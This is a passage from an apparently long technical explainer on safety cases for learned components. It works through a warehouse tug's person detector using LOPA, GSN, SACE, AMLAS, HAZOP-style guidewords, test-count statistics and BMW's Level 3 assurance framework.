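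Doubt about the argument can matter more than doubt about any one figure. The tug's estimate is 0.00006 strikes a year. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the list of initiating events has missed something like the blind corner, which would cause 0.01 strikes a year. The average over both possibilities is:

0.99 × 0.00006 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00016 strikes a year

That is over the target, and most of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Another scanner would hardly change it, so the warehouse would do better to spend the money on looking for blind corners.

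### Calculating confidence through an argument

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the top goal from judgements about the evidence. Some use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Others score belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, to distinguish ignorance from evenly split evidence.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a method of the second kind called Subjective Logic. (This is Jessica Kelly, not Tim.) With r pieces of evidence in favour and s against, the scores are:

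belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 18 perfect trials give a belief of 0.9, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The 198 trials give 0.945, 0.045 and 0.01. The lower uncertainty reflects how much more is known about the second model. The reviewer then scores the inference that good trials in the manufacturer's hall mean good performance in the warehouse. If the reviewer gives this inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, the belief passed up to the goal for the first model falls to about 0.86 and the uncertainty rises to about 0.14.

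These scores are easy to misread because two different numbers might reasonably be called confidence. Scores built from trial counts estimate the chance that the tag stop will work next time, which is different from the chance that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then altered it slightly to see whether the answer stayed sensible. For nine techniques, they found an altered example whose answer was not sensible. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no example they could reproduce and the third's example did not suit the test.

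Plenty of good evidence commonly hid a gap or a bad result elsewhere. One of the twelve techniques, for example, takes averages. If 19 hazards score 1 and the twentieth scores 0 because nobody has dealt with it, the average is still 0.95. Some results also depended on how finely the analyst had divided up the hazards, which is largely arbitrary.

Only two of the techniques came with any test involving people. In one, 31 master's students judged short arguments. The technique's answers differed from a student's by about as much as the student's own two judgments of the same thing differed from each other. That is mildly encouraging, but the researchers used the students' answers both to tune the technique and to test it. The other test was a survey of 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but such opinions are weak evidence that it does.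 Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend these techniques for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until they are better validated.

The 2026 proposal by Herd and colleagues repairs some weaknesses in earlier work. They use a "compositional semantics", a set of rules that gives every element and link a fixed meaning, so that confidence in the whole follows from confidence in the parts. They score each inference, whereas some earlier methods assumed that splitting a goal into smaller goals added no doubt. Doubt about an assumption is applied once and marked as used, so that it does not reduce confidence again higher up. The analyst must also decide whether the goals below a strategy are all necessary, are alternatives, or are separate lines of support for the same claim.

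That last decision can greatly change the result. In their example, two goals support the claim that a hazard is controlled, and one has no evidence at all. They treat the goals as separate lines of support, so if the evidence for the other goal is perfect, belief in the claim is 0.91. If both goals were necessary, the same rules would give about 0.3. The GSN diagrams for the two cases could differ only in the wording of the strategy. An analyst who chose the wrong category would hide missing evidence in much the way Graydon and Holloway warned about.

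Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for combining evidence mostly assume the pieces of evidence are independent, which is often untrue in practice, and that large arguments need a great many expert judgements. They support the method with a single worked example, a kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate in 2016. For now, the scores seem most useful for finding weak points. If changing one judgement changes the top score a lot, a reviewer should examine that judgement first.

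### Assurance 2.0

Rushby wrote in 2015 that there was no generally accepted way to assess arguments whose evidence makes a conclusion likely without proving it. Assurance 2.0, which he later developed with Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, is meant to confine this problem to a few places. Each step should be deductive where possible, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. An author who cannot make a step deductive has usually left out a claim and needs to add it. The remaining doubt is then mainly about whether the evidence supports the lowest claims.

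In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge evidence partly by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The manufacturer's trials in an open hall would have gone equally well whether or not steel racking blocks the signal, so even a large number of them is no evidence on that point, and a few trials between the racks would be stronger evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby also make it routine for the team to record and investigate each doubt, or "defeater". The team then changes the argument, shows that the doubt is mistaken, or accepts it as a residual doubt and gives a reason. They want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Probabilities can help compare the strength of different parts of the argument, but they come after the logic and do not replace it. Chen and colleagues applied the approach to self-driving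 vehicles in 2025.

Nobody can be certain of having thought of every doubt, so indefeasibility remains a judgement, and a biased team could reach it too early. But the approach does make the team state which doubts it has accepted. The warehouse team might reasonably accept that a visitor will sometimes lose a tag, because the supervisor's count provides a figure for this, and the total can still be acceptable if that figure is small. It could not accept "there may be other blind corners" in the same way, because nobody has counted those.

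## Setting and arguing safety requirements for a learned component

The tug's goal structure still has nothing under G6, the claim that the person detector misses at most 1 in 100 of the people who cross close in front of the tug. Nobody can test G6 until someone specifies which people it covers, at what distance and in what light. McDermid and colleagues explain why this problem is greater for autonomous machines. A person told to drive from York to London fills in whatever the instruction leaves out, but the developers of a self-driving machine must supply those details or leave the machine to decide them.

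### From "do not hit people" to a testable requirement

The detection distance comes from the tug's braking. The figures here are illustrative. The tug's top speed is 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk. When the detector finds somebody, the tug brakes gently to keep its load in place and takes 1.5 metres to stop. The camera takes ten images a second, and the software brakes once it has found a person in three of the last ten. That can take a second, during which the tug travels another 1.5 metres. The scanner reacts to anything within 2 metres and should seldom have to, so the tug should come to rest at least that far from the person:

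1.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 5 metres

The rest of the requirement comes mostly from looking at the warehouse.

| Condition | What the detector must cover | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | People visible 5 metres ahead | Braking calculation |
| Speed | Tug at up to 1.5 metres a second; people standing, walking or running | Speed limiter and site observation |
| Lighting | 100 to 500 lux, with and without low sun through the dock door | Light survey |
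| Clothing | Uniforms, high-visibility vests, dark coats, hoods | Staff and delivery drivers |
| Posture | Standing, bending, crouching, kneeling, lying | List of warehouse tasks |
| Visible part | At least a third of the body | Photographs of people behind carts and boxes |
| Tolerated misses | 1 person in 100 | LOPA table |

The team also needs a limit on stops for people who are not there, since an unexpected stop can itself be a hazard.

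The last row needs careful wording because the LOPA table is based on counts of people, while detector test results are usually based on counts of images. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a detector that missed a third of all images would fail to trigger the brakes for only about 1 person in 300. But ten images of the same person are nearly alike. If the detector misses a worker crouching in a dark coat in the first image, it will probably miss that worker in the other nine. The tester should therefore count the people for whom the tug fails to brake in time.

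An overall miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one posture. If 2 in 100 people are crouching, and the detector misses half of them and nobody else, its overall miss rate is 1 in 100, which meets the requirement. Yet the scanner and tag stop may also miss crouching people. A separate limit for each posture would expose this problem.

Even so, the list omits many cases, such as people on ladders, in wheelchairs or sitting on pallet trucks. It also omits anyone who steps out from behind racking three metres ahead, because they were never visible at five metres. G6 covers that person, since the LOPA table counts everyone who crosses close in front of the tug. The detector could therefore pass every test even if G6 were false.

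### How SACE supplies the requirements

A team that writes such a list from memory will forget things. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give a more systematic route from hazard to requirement. SACE is the University of York's guidance for whole autonomous systems. It has eight stages, each with a GSN pattern:

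1. Define what the system does by itself, where it operates and what situations it will meet there.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios.
3. Write a "safe operating concept", which sets requirements on the behaviour of the whole system.
4. Divide those requirements among the parts, one level of design at a time.
5. Justify the design at each level.
6. Look for hazardous failures that the design itself could introduce.
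7. Argue that the system stays safe outside its intended conditions.
8. Verify the system.

In the second stage, for each decision the machine makes, the analyst compares what is really there, what the machine perceives and what it might do. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of an office robot that may have an object in its path and can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. If the object is there but the robot has not detected it and carries on, they collide. Stopping may also be hazardous, because the robot could block the way. The equivalent hazardous scenario for the tug is that a person is in its path as it follows its route, and it continues at the same speed.

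In the third stage, the team turns this into a requirement that the tug stop before reaching anybody in its path. The guidance calls for this requirement to cover the whole machine, so it does not yet mention the camera. In the fourth stage, the team sets a stopping distance for the brakes and the 5-metre requirement for the detector. At each level, somebody must explain why the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the broader one. When a requirement reaches a learned component, the team can switch to AMLAS, York's companion method for machine learning.

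The first stage depends on describing the surroundings in enough detail. A description of an office that lists "doors" without their material would not show that some sensors cannot detect translucent ones. Too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse, though software may help to explore them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) identifies several uses for generated scenarios: finding hazardous interactions, testing the edge of the operating conditions and verifying the finished system.

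SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. For the tug, the LOPA target can serve as that definition. Without a figure like this, the detector's tolerated miss rate would have no basis.

### Hazard analysis adapted to perception and learning

Molloy and McDermid (2022) observed in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the learned component, but that they knew of no analysis method for finding those requirements. They adapted HAZOP's guidewords, short prompts for imagining deviations from a design. The table applies their ten guidewords to the tug.

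| Guideword | Deviation | Example on the tug |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses something relevant | A crouching worker goes unseen |
| More | Finds more things than are relevant | Reflections appear as several people |
| Less | Finds fewer things than it should | It misses several people in a group |
| As well as | Finds something that is not there | A hanging coat appears as a person |
| Part of | Misses something, perhaps because it is partly hidden | Legs under a half-raised shutter |
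| Other than | Puts something in the wrong class | A kneeling worker becomes a box |
| Reverse | Gets a direction or sign wrong | A person approaching seems to be leaving |
| Early | Finds something sooner than necessary | The tug stops for somebody far away |
| Late | Finds something too late | It first finds a person at 3 metres |
| Intermittent | Finds something in some images only | It finds a person in two images out of ten |

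For each scenario, the team applies the guidewords to the information the machine relies on. It records the resulting hazard, the situation, the consequences, the possible causes and any new requirement. In the lane-keeping example, "as well as" prompts the team to consider a car that treats a cycle lane as part of the road. In the tug example, "intermittent" directs the team to the rule of three images in ten, under which the tug would ignore a person detected in only two.

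Molloy and McDermid use the guidewords to describe the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car was "late" in identifying her as a pedestrian, doing so only 1.2 seconds before impact. Its classification of her was also "intermittent". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it predicted her path badly. A limit on missed objects would not have addressed this, because the car had repeatedly detected something there. The requirement also had to cover what happened to an object's history when its classification changed.

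The method has had little testing. Molloy and McDermid demonstrate it on driving functions described in general terms, and they were starting to apply it to a small delivery robot. They analyse each type of sensor separately and leave common cause failures for later work. Some guidewords also overlap, as the table suggests.

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend the safety analysis to how developers built the learned component. Their method, HILLS, applies guidewords separately to the whole system, the development of the model and the inside of the network. They test it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock.

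At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic path, for example when camera data stop arriving. An acoustic guidance system is one remedy. At the development level, "wrong label" means that people mislabelled the training pictures, which lowers accuracy. Inside the network, a badly chosen setting can discard part of the image. Qi and colleagues call the problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards" because they can do harm only through the rest of the vehicle. They also add guidewords such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered.

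HILLS would prompt the tug's team to ask whether anyone had labelled crouching people as boxes. It helps less with setting the requirement. One of its remedies is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", but it leaves X, the figure the team needs, unspecified. Qi and colleagues suggest connecting the levels with a Bayesian network, but its probabilities are only illustrative. Their other method relies on analysts choosing matching guidewords, which they acknowledge is subjective.

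### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), follows a stop sign detector through all six AMLAS stages.

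| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the GSN pattern claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements; system and environment descriptions | Requirements in machine-learning terms; validation results | The translated requirements are valid, and the model satisfies them |
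| 3. Data | Machine-learning requirements | Data requirements; three sets of data; validation results | The data requirements are sufficient, and the data meet them |
| 4. Learning | Machine-learning requirements; development and internal test data | Model; development log; internal test results | The model passes the internal tests, and the way developers built it was suitable |
| 5. Verification | Model; machine-learning requirements; separate verification data | Verification results; justification of the data | Independent verification shows that the model satisfies each requirement |
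| 6. Deployment | Model; system and environment descriptions; details of the hardware and software | Log of assumptions; integration test results | The component still satisfies its requirements in the real system, and somebody manages any broken assumptions |

In the first stage, the team considers how many stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles, how many signs the car will encounter and what distance it needs to brake. In the example, this leads to three requirements. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of the sign. It must keep false detections to fewer than 1% of images, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The first requirement has the same problem as the tug's. If a tester pools the images of every sign, a detector could pass even if it misses 1 sign in 20 in every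 image.

The second stage translates these requirements into a measure that machine-learning engineers use. The example requires a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how closely the detector's boxes match the true ones. The detector must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Paterson and colleagues say that one threshold is rarely enough for safety, and that the team must show that a detector reaching the required score also meets the three original requirements. That would be hard, because accurate boxes and few false detections can offset frequent misses in the score. Keeping a separate limit on misses seems safer.

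In the third stage, the team checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The six ranges in the example give 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. The example's images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that UK roads do not use. The team also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. A tug trained on photographs from another warehouse would need similar checks for uniforms and racking.

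The fourth stage produces many candidate models. From those that pass the internal tests, the team chooses the one that best balances misses and false alarms, and records why.

In the fifth stage, the verification team tests the chosen model on data that its developers have not used. These data are chosen to include a large share of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so the miss rate in these tests does not estimate the miss rate on an ordinary day. Sometimes the team can prove mathematically that fog below a certain density will not change the model's answer, but the proof covers only the images in the test set and depends on how well the equations represent fog.

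The sixth stage checks that the model still works on the car's own hardware. In the example, the network has to be compressed to run on a small onboard computer. Compression may make it less accurate, so the team repeats the verification on the compressed version.

Developers have used AMLAS for pedestrian emergency braking, wildfire alerts and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The sepsis team found the first two stages particularly difficult and needed clinicians, engineers and machine-learning developers to define unsafe treatment together. These cases show that teams can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues were still evaluating AMLAS in 2025 and list three open questions: how to define precise safety measures, how to justify the choice of data, and how to check that the requirements remain valid in use.

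The first pattern also contains an assumption, A1.1, that the system safety process has identified the component's requirements. AMLAS therefore leaves the completeness of the requirements to the earlier analysis, so a team also needs SACE or a similar process.

### SimLingo and requirements in ordinary language

A stop sign is easier to define than safe behaviour for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or reverse, and the system has to determine whether that is safe. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) develop GSN patterns for these systems in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* and apply them to one called SimLingo.

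They began with an automotive hazard analysis and listed five things SimLingo should do: process camera information properly, reach its destination, comment on the driving situation, align its "action space" and reject dangerous instructions. They combined these functions with nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They also extended the hazard analysis to record what should happen when an instruction is safe.

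The goal of one resulting pattern is that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the goal of the other is that it accepts safe ones. Each goal divides into subgoals for the driving situations. Yu and colleagues derived the second goal, which was not among the five functions, from the need to reach the destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. It is therefore based partly on the simulator's scoring system.

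Little evidence supports the argument. Yu and colleagues report no test results for how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction or accepts a safe one. The top goal, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, has the CARLA driving simulator as its context, so even good results would not support a claim about safety on real roads. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or hostile instructions, inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty for future work.

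The requirement is also incomplete. Yu and colleagues conclude that somebody must explicitly label instructions as safe or dangerous, and that the right label depends on the situation. "Turn left" may be harmless now and fatal ten seconds later. The nine situations describe what the car is doing, such as slowing down, but not who is nearby, how fast they are moving or whether the road is wet. A test based only on those nine labels could pass a car that reverses on command when a child is behind it.

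### Whether passing the test supports safety

Good test results support the claim that the detector meets its written requirement. They support safety only if the requirement covers the people whom the tug will actually meet. The tug's overall miss rate can be written as:

overall miss rate = (1 − u) × m + u × q

Here m is the miss rate for people the requirement covers, u is the share of close crossings by people it does not cover, and q is the miss rate for those people. Requirement-based tests measure m.

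Suppose m is 0.01, as G6 requires, and that in 1 close crossing in 20, somebody steps out less than 5 metres ahead, too close for the detector to stop the tug in time. The overall miss rate is then about 0.06, which raises the row for missed people in the tug's LOPA table from 0.00001 to 0.00006 strikes a year. The total reaches 0.00011, over the target of 0.0001. Even if the detector never missed anybody in testing, the total would be 0.0001, and the top goal requires less than that.

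Hawkins and colleagues warn in SACE that a system can meet all its identified safety requirements and still do something hazardous. Three possible responses address different parts of this problem.

Restricting the operational design domain reduces u. SACE includes "reduced operating domains", which are tighter limits that apply under stated conditions. If the tug slowed to 0.75 metres a second near the ends of the racking, the distance it needs would fall from 5 metres to about 3.1, and fewer people would step out within that distance. But a team can write limits only for conditions it has thought of, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that no list of scenarios for a complex, open environment can be exhaustive. A locked gate that admits only trained staff prevents some situations the team has not foreseen, whereas a rule against ladders covers only ladders and works only when people obey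 it.

Monitoring the assumptions helps measure u. Under AMLAS, the team monitors the component's performance in use and watches for changes that make the requirements unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer that could classify a sample correctly while marking too little of the tissue. The designers had missed this hazard, and its discovery in use led the team to revisit the hazard analysis. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also bases completeness on continuous review, and accepts that some hazards may be found only in simulation or after deployment. However, the first sign of a missed hazard may be an injury. Somebody also has to decide what to monitor, and Hawkins and colleagues call defining a runtime monitor's limits one of the biggest challenges in using one.

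A high q is more tolerable when the safety argument covers the whole system. The tug's scanner stops for any object, so nobody has to define a person for it. With the scanner and tag stop in place, the tug meets its target as long as the detector's overall miss rate stays below 5 in 100. The tug has this margin only if the other safeguards work for the people the detector misses. SimLingo's only sensor is a camera, so it has no separate scanner to provide such a margin.

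Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, conclude that extensions to conventional assurance, combined in one framework, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. That seems about right for the tug, where the responses reinforce one another but none of them proves that the list is complete. The safety case can at least make the remaining doubt visible by dividing G6 in two:

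- G6 (goal): The detector misses at most 1 in 100 of these people.
  - S4 (strategy): Argument over people whom the written requirement covers and people whom it does not.
    - G17 (goal, undeveloped): The detector misses at most 1 in 200 of the people whom the requirement covers.
    - G18 (goal, undeveloped): At most 1 in 200 close crossings involve somebody whom the requirement does not cover.

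If both goals are true, G6 holds even if the detector misses everybody outside the requirement. AMLAS can support G17, although the team still has to work out how many tests it needs. G18 needs evidence from the warehouse. At 10 close crossings a year, the team would wait decades to see enough. It would instead have to study footage of ordinary crossings and argue that the close ones involve the same kinds of people. That argument may fail, because somebody who steps out from behind racking is more likely than most people to end up close to the tug.

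## How much risk reduction to credit to a learned component

G17 in the tug's goal structure is the claim that the person detector misses at most 1 in 200 of the people its requirement covers. Nothing supports that claim yet, but a long enough run of successful tests could, and the required length is easy to calculate. However, the same run can justify different entries in a LOPA table, or no entry, depending on what the detector is used for.

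### Settling the component's role

An analyst can find a component's role by asking what would happen if it failed while everything else worked normally. If that failure alone would put the machine on course to hurt somebody, the component creates demands on the safeguards, and its failures count toward the frequency of an initiating event. If something else would have to go wrong first, and the component could then prevent the harm, it may be a protection layer. If its failure would make no difference to the hazardous event, it does not belong in the table.

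The same detector can have any of these roles. On the tug, each person it misses is a demand on the scanner. On a forklift with a human driver, the driver's inattention would be the initiating event, and the detector might be a layer if it were wired to the brakes. In a camera that only counts people for a warehouse traffic report, the detector would neither cause an initiating event nor be a layer.

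The detector's role can also change from row to row. If a fault in the navigation software steered the tug onto the walkway, the detector could be a layer against that fault, unless navigation used the same camera and a dirty lens had caused the error.

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a finer classification in a technical report, TR 5469. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), defines six usage levels. The warehouse examples here are invented.

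| Level | Use of the AI technology | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions | A detector that triggers a forklift's emergency stop |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, where it cannot make those decisions | Software that warns of dust on the scanner window |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes the scanner's stopping logic |
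| B2 | Only in development, with no automated decisions possible | A tool that suggests scenes to test |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The tug's detector in ordinary driving |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Software that reads labels on carts |

The tug's detector matches the draft's example of Level C, a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. It fits the accompanying note less well, because the note describes techniques whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the detector missed everybody, the tug would strike people about ten times as often as the target allows. Keeping its miss rate below 5 in 100, as the target requires, reduces the risk twentyfold. Treating its misses as initiating events prevents double counting, but doesn't reduce how much the warehouse relies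 on the detector or how much evidence it needs for it.

### Why an image score is not a PFD

For the tug, a demand is one person crossing close in front, whereas detectors are usually scored per image. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists separate performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. A sequence is the closest of these to a demand, because one sequence can cover a whole encounter.

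The image score can greatly overstate how reliably the detector finds people. Suppose 100 people cross in front of the tug. Ninety-five walk in plain view for 20 seconds, which gives 200 images of each. The other five step out from behind a cart and are in view for one second, or ten images each. If the detector finds the first group in every image and the second group in none, it misses only 50 of 19,050 images, or about 1 in 380, but 1 person in 20. People who appear suddenly contribute few images to the average, and they are the ones the tug is most likely to hit.

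The score can also be too pessimistic. A detector that missed everybody in one image out of ten would have a miss rate of 10%, but the tug would still brake for every person, because its software requires only three detections in ten images to brake.

A learned component can give a wrong output without failing. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft whose neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline. Every estimate is slightly wrong, but an error counts as a failure of the network only when it exceeds a stated limit. Whether the aircraft then leaves the runway depends on the rest of the system.

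For the tug, the tester has to decide whether a late detection counts as a failure. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first car that lets the driver look away from the road. They record the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle, rather than a simple pass or fail, because late braking can still prevent a collision or reduce its speed. LOPA cannot use this detail. A warehouse that counts every late detection as a miss will overstate the risk somewhat, which is safer than understating it.

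### How many tests

Suppose testers stage n encounters and the tug brakes in time at every one. If the true PFD is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the PFD is no worse than p, the run has to be long enough that a component with a PFD of p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

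n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.005 | 598 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

For small PFDs, the number of tests required is about 3 divided by p, so each further tenfold reduction in risk takes about ten times as many tests. G17 requires 598 tests. The manufacturer bases its claim for the tag stop on 18 trials, which is fewer than the 29 needed even for a PFD of 0.1.

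The exercise can continue after one miss, but the miss raises the number of encounters required for G17 to 947. Before starting, the team should decide how many encounters to stage, because testers who can stop whenever the figures look good will sometimes stop after a lucky run.

The 95% limit is higher than the best estimate of the PFD. Werling and colleagues estimate the PFD as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which is the average failure rate given the test results, assuming every rate was equally likely before the tests. After 299 successes, this gives 0.0033, a third of the 95% limit. The average suits the multiplication in a LOPA table if that assumption is reasonable, while the limit suits an "at most" claim such as G17. An analyst could defend using either in the table, but should state which one it uses.

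### What can invalidate the count

The calculation assumes that the test encounters resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. But developers often collect balanced data so that the network has plenty of examples of every category, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 people who are upright and 1 in 10 who are crouching, and 2% of the people who cross are crouching. Its real miss rate is about 0.003. A test with equal numbers of each would give about 0.05, and a test with nobody crouching would give 0.001. To address this, BMW's engineers measured how often different conditions occurred in data from customers' cars, then drew their test-track experiments at random from that distribution. The warehouse could do something similar with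 its camera footage, though a new uniform or type of cart would make the old proportions wrong.

Repeated passes by the same person are unlikely to be independent tests. If 20 employees each walk past the tug 30 times, the 600 encounters would appear to be enough for G17, but a detector that finds someone on the first pass will probably find the same person, in the same clothes and light, on the other 29. In the worst case, the exercise counts as only 20 independent tests, which can show only that the PFD is below about 0.14 at 95% confidence. Testing more people, on different days and in different places, would provide more evidence than adding passes.

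The component must also stay the same. Retraining the network, compressing it or moving the camera creates a different detector, and the earlier successes may not apply to it. ISO/IEC warn that a model that keeps learning in use gradually drifts from the behaviour engineers tested.

Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data from every experiment so that they can run new software on the old encounters, which reduces the work each update requires. They recommend, as AMLAS does, withholding the validation data from the developers, since a perfect score could otherwise mean only that the developers had fixed the failures they had seen.

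### Breakdowns and performance limits

The scanner's breakdowns and the detector's misses can each give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, but they cause different numbers of accidents when demands are frequent.

Multiplying the scanner's PFD by the number of demands can greatly overestimate how often the scanner will fail to stop the tug. In the busier warehouse example, with 0.02 hidden faults a year, a yearly test and 100 demands a year, this method gives one such event a year, although the scanner breaks down only once in 50 years.

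Suppose the warehouse repairs the scanner after the first such event. If faults and demands occur at random and there are D demands a year, the chance that a demand reveals a fault before the yearly test does is:

1 − (1 − e⁻ᴰ) / D

Multiplying this by 0.02 gives the yearly number of events for the scanner. For a learned component that misses 1 in 100 people, the number is D × 0.01.

| Demands a year | Events a year, scanner breakdowns | Events a year, learned component's misses |
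|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00097 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 1 |

The scanner's event rate cannot exceed 0.02 a year, while the learned component's rises in proportion to the demand rate. At 0.1 demands a year, the figure in the tug's current LOPA table, the two event rates are almost equal, and the scanner's PFD is a fair measure.

IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, rates a safety function by PFD if it faces at most one demand a year, and by dangerous failures per hour if it faces more. The scanner's 0.02 failures a year is about 2 per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. The detector faces 10 close crossings a year, so if it misses 1 person in 100, it fails 0.1 times a year, or about 11 times per million hours. That rate is just too high for SIL 1, although a PFD of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.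 A supplier who quotes only the more favorable measure may not be lying, but a buyer should ask how many demands a year the figure is based on.

Real components have both kinds of failure. The tug's camera can break, and the scanner may miss a person because they are lying below its beam. The analyst should therefore estimate breakdowns and misses separately and add the resulting events. A yearly test shortens the time a breakdown stays hidden, but it does not reduce misses unless somebody uses the results to change the detector.

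### A reliability model tested on two vehicles

Counting successful encounters treats the detector as a black box. Dong and colleagues try to get more from each test by also examining how the network behaves on slight variations of an image. Their measure is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, which they describe as an extension of the PFD. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

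probability of misclassification = Σ (share of real inputs in cell) × (chance of error in cell)

Operational data are used to estimate the share of inputs that fall in each cell of the input space. The chance of error in a cell is estimated by testing many random variations of the input at its centre. Weighting each cell's chance of error by its share makes common situations count more than rare ones. An ordinary test score does this only if situations appear in the test set in the same proportions as in operation.

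Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a puzzle set by Siemens, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. With 62,500 cells, the estimated error was 0.0049, compared with 0.018 on an ordinary test set. The lower figure deserves caution because, where a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct. A region in which the network was consistently wrong would therefore appear almost free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such regions exist. Their published upper limit of 0.004899 also seems too close to the estimate. If the spread they print is a variance, as they label it, the limit should be nearer 0.009.

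The space of possible camera images has far too many cells to test them all. For a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise pipes, barrels and other objects, the researchers compressed each image to eight numbers and tested a sample of cells. They did much the same for a small physical ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Training the underwater vehicle's network on deliberately altered images lowered its estimated error. The same kind of training cut the ground robot's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the results suggested that such a loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

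These trials show that engineers can apply the method to real cameras, but not that its estimates are right, because Dong and colleagues compare versions of a network with each other rather than with failures counted over many missions. The model rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the data represent actual use, and it covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave locating an object, following it from image to image and detecting it in time for future work, and the tug needs at least timely detection. For now, the model looks more useful for comparing two detectors than for supplying a PFD.

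### BMW's approved traffic-jam system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind its development and regulatory approval, but warn that they sacrificed some realism for clarity when choosing the numbers in their examples. The figures below therefore illustrate the method and should not be read as estimates of the car's safety.

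BMW's acceptance criterion is a "positive risk balance", which means that using the system must lead to fewer injuries than human driving. The requirement applies separately to three levels, any injury, severe injury or worse, and death:

k × system's injury rate < human drivers' injury rate

The factor k is greater than 1 and provides a safety margin. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, so the limit for severe injury or worse is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour before applying the margin. The system's rate excludes collisions that other road users cause and the car could not prevent, so a fair comparison would exclude them from the human figures too.

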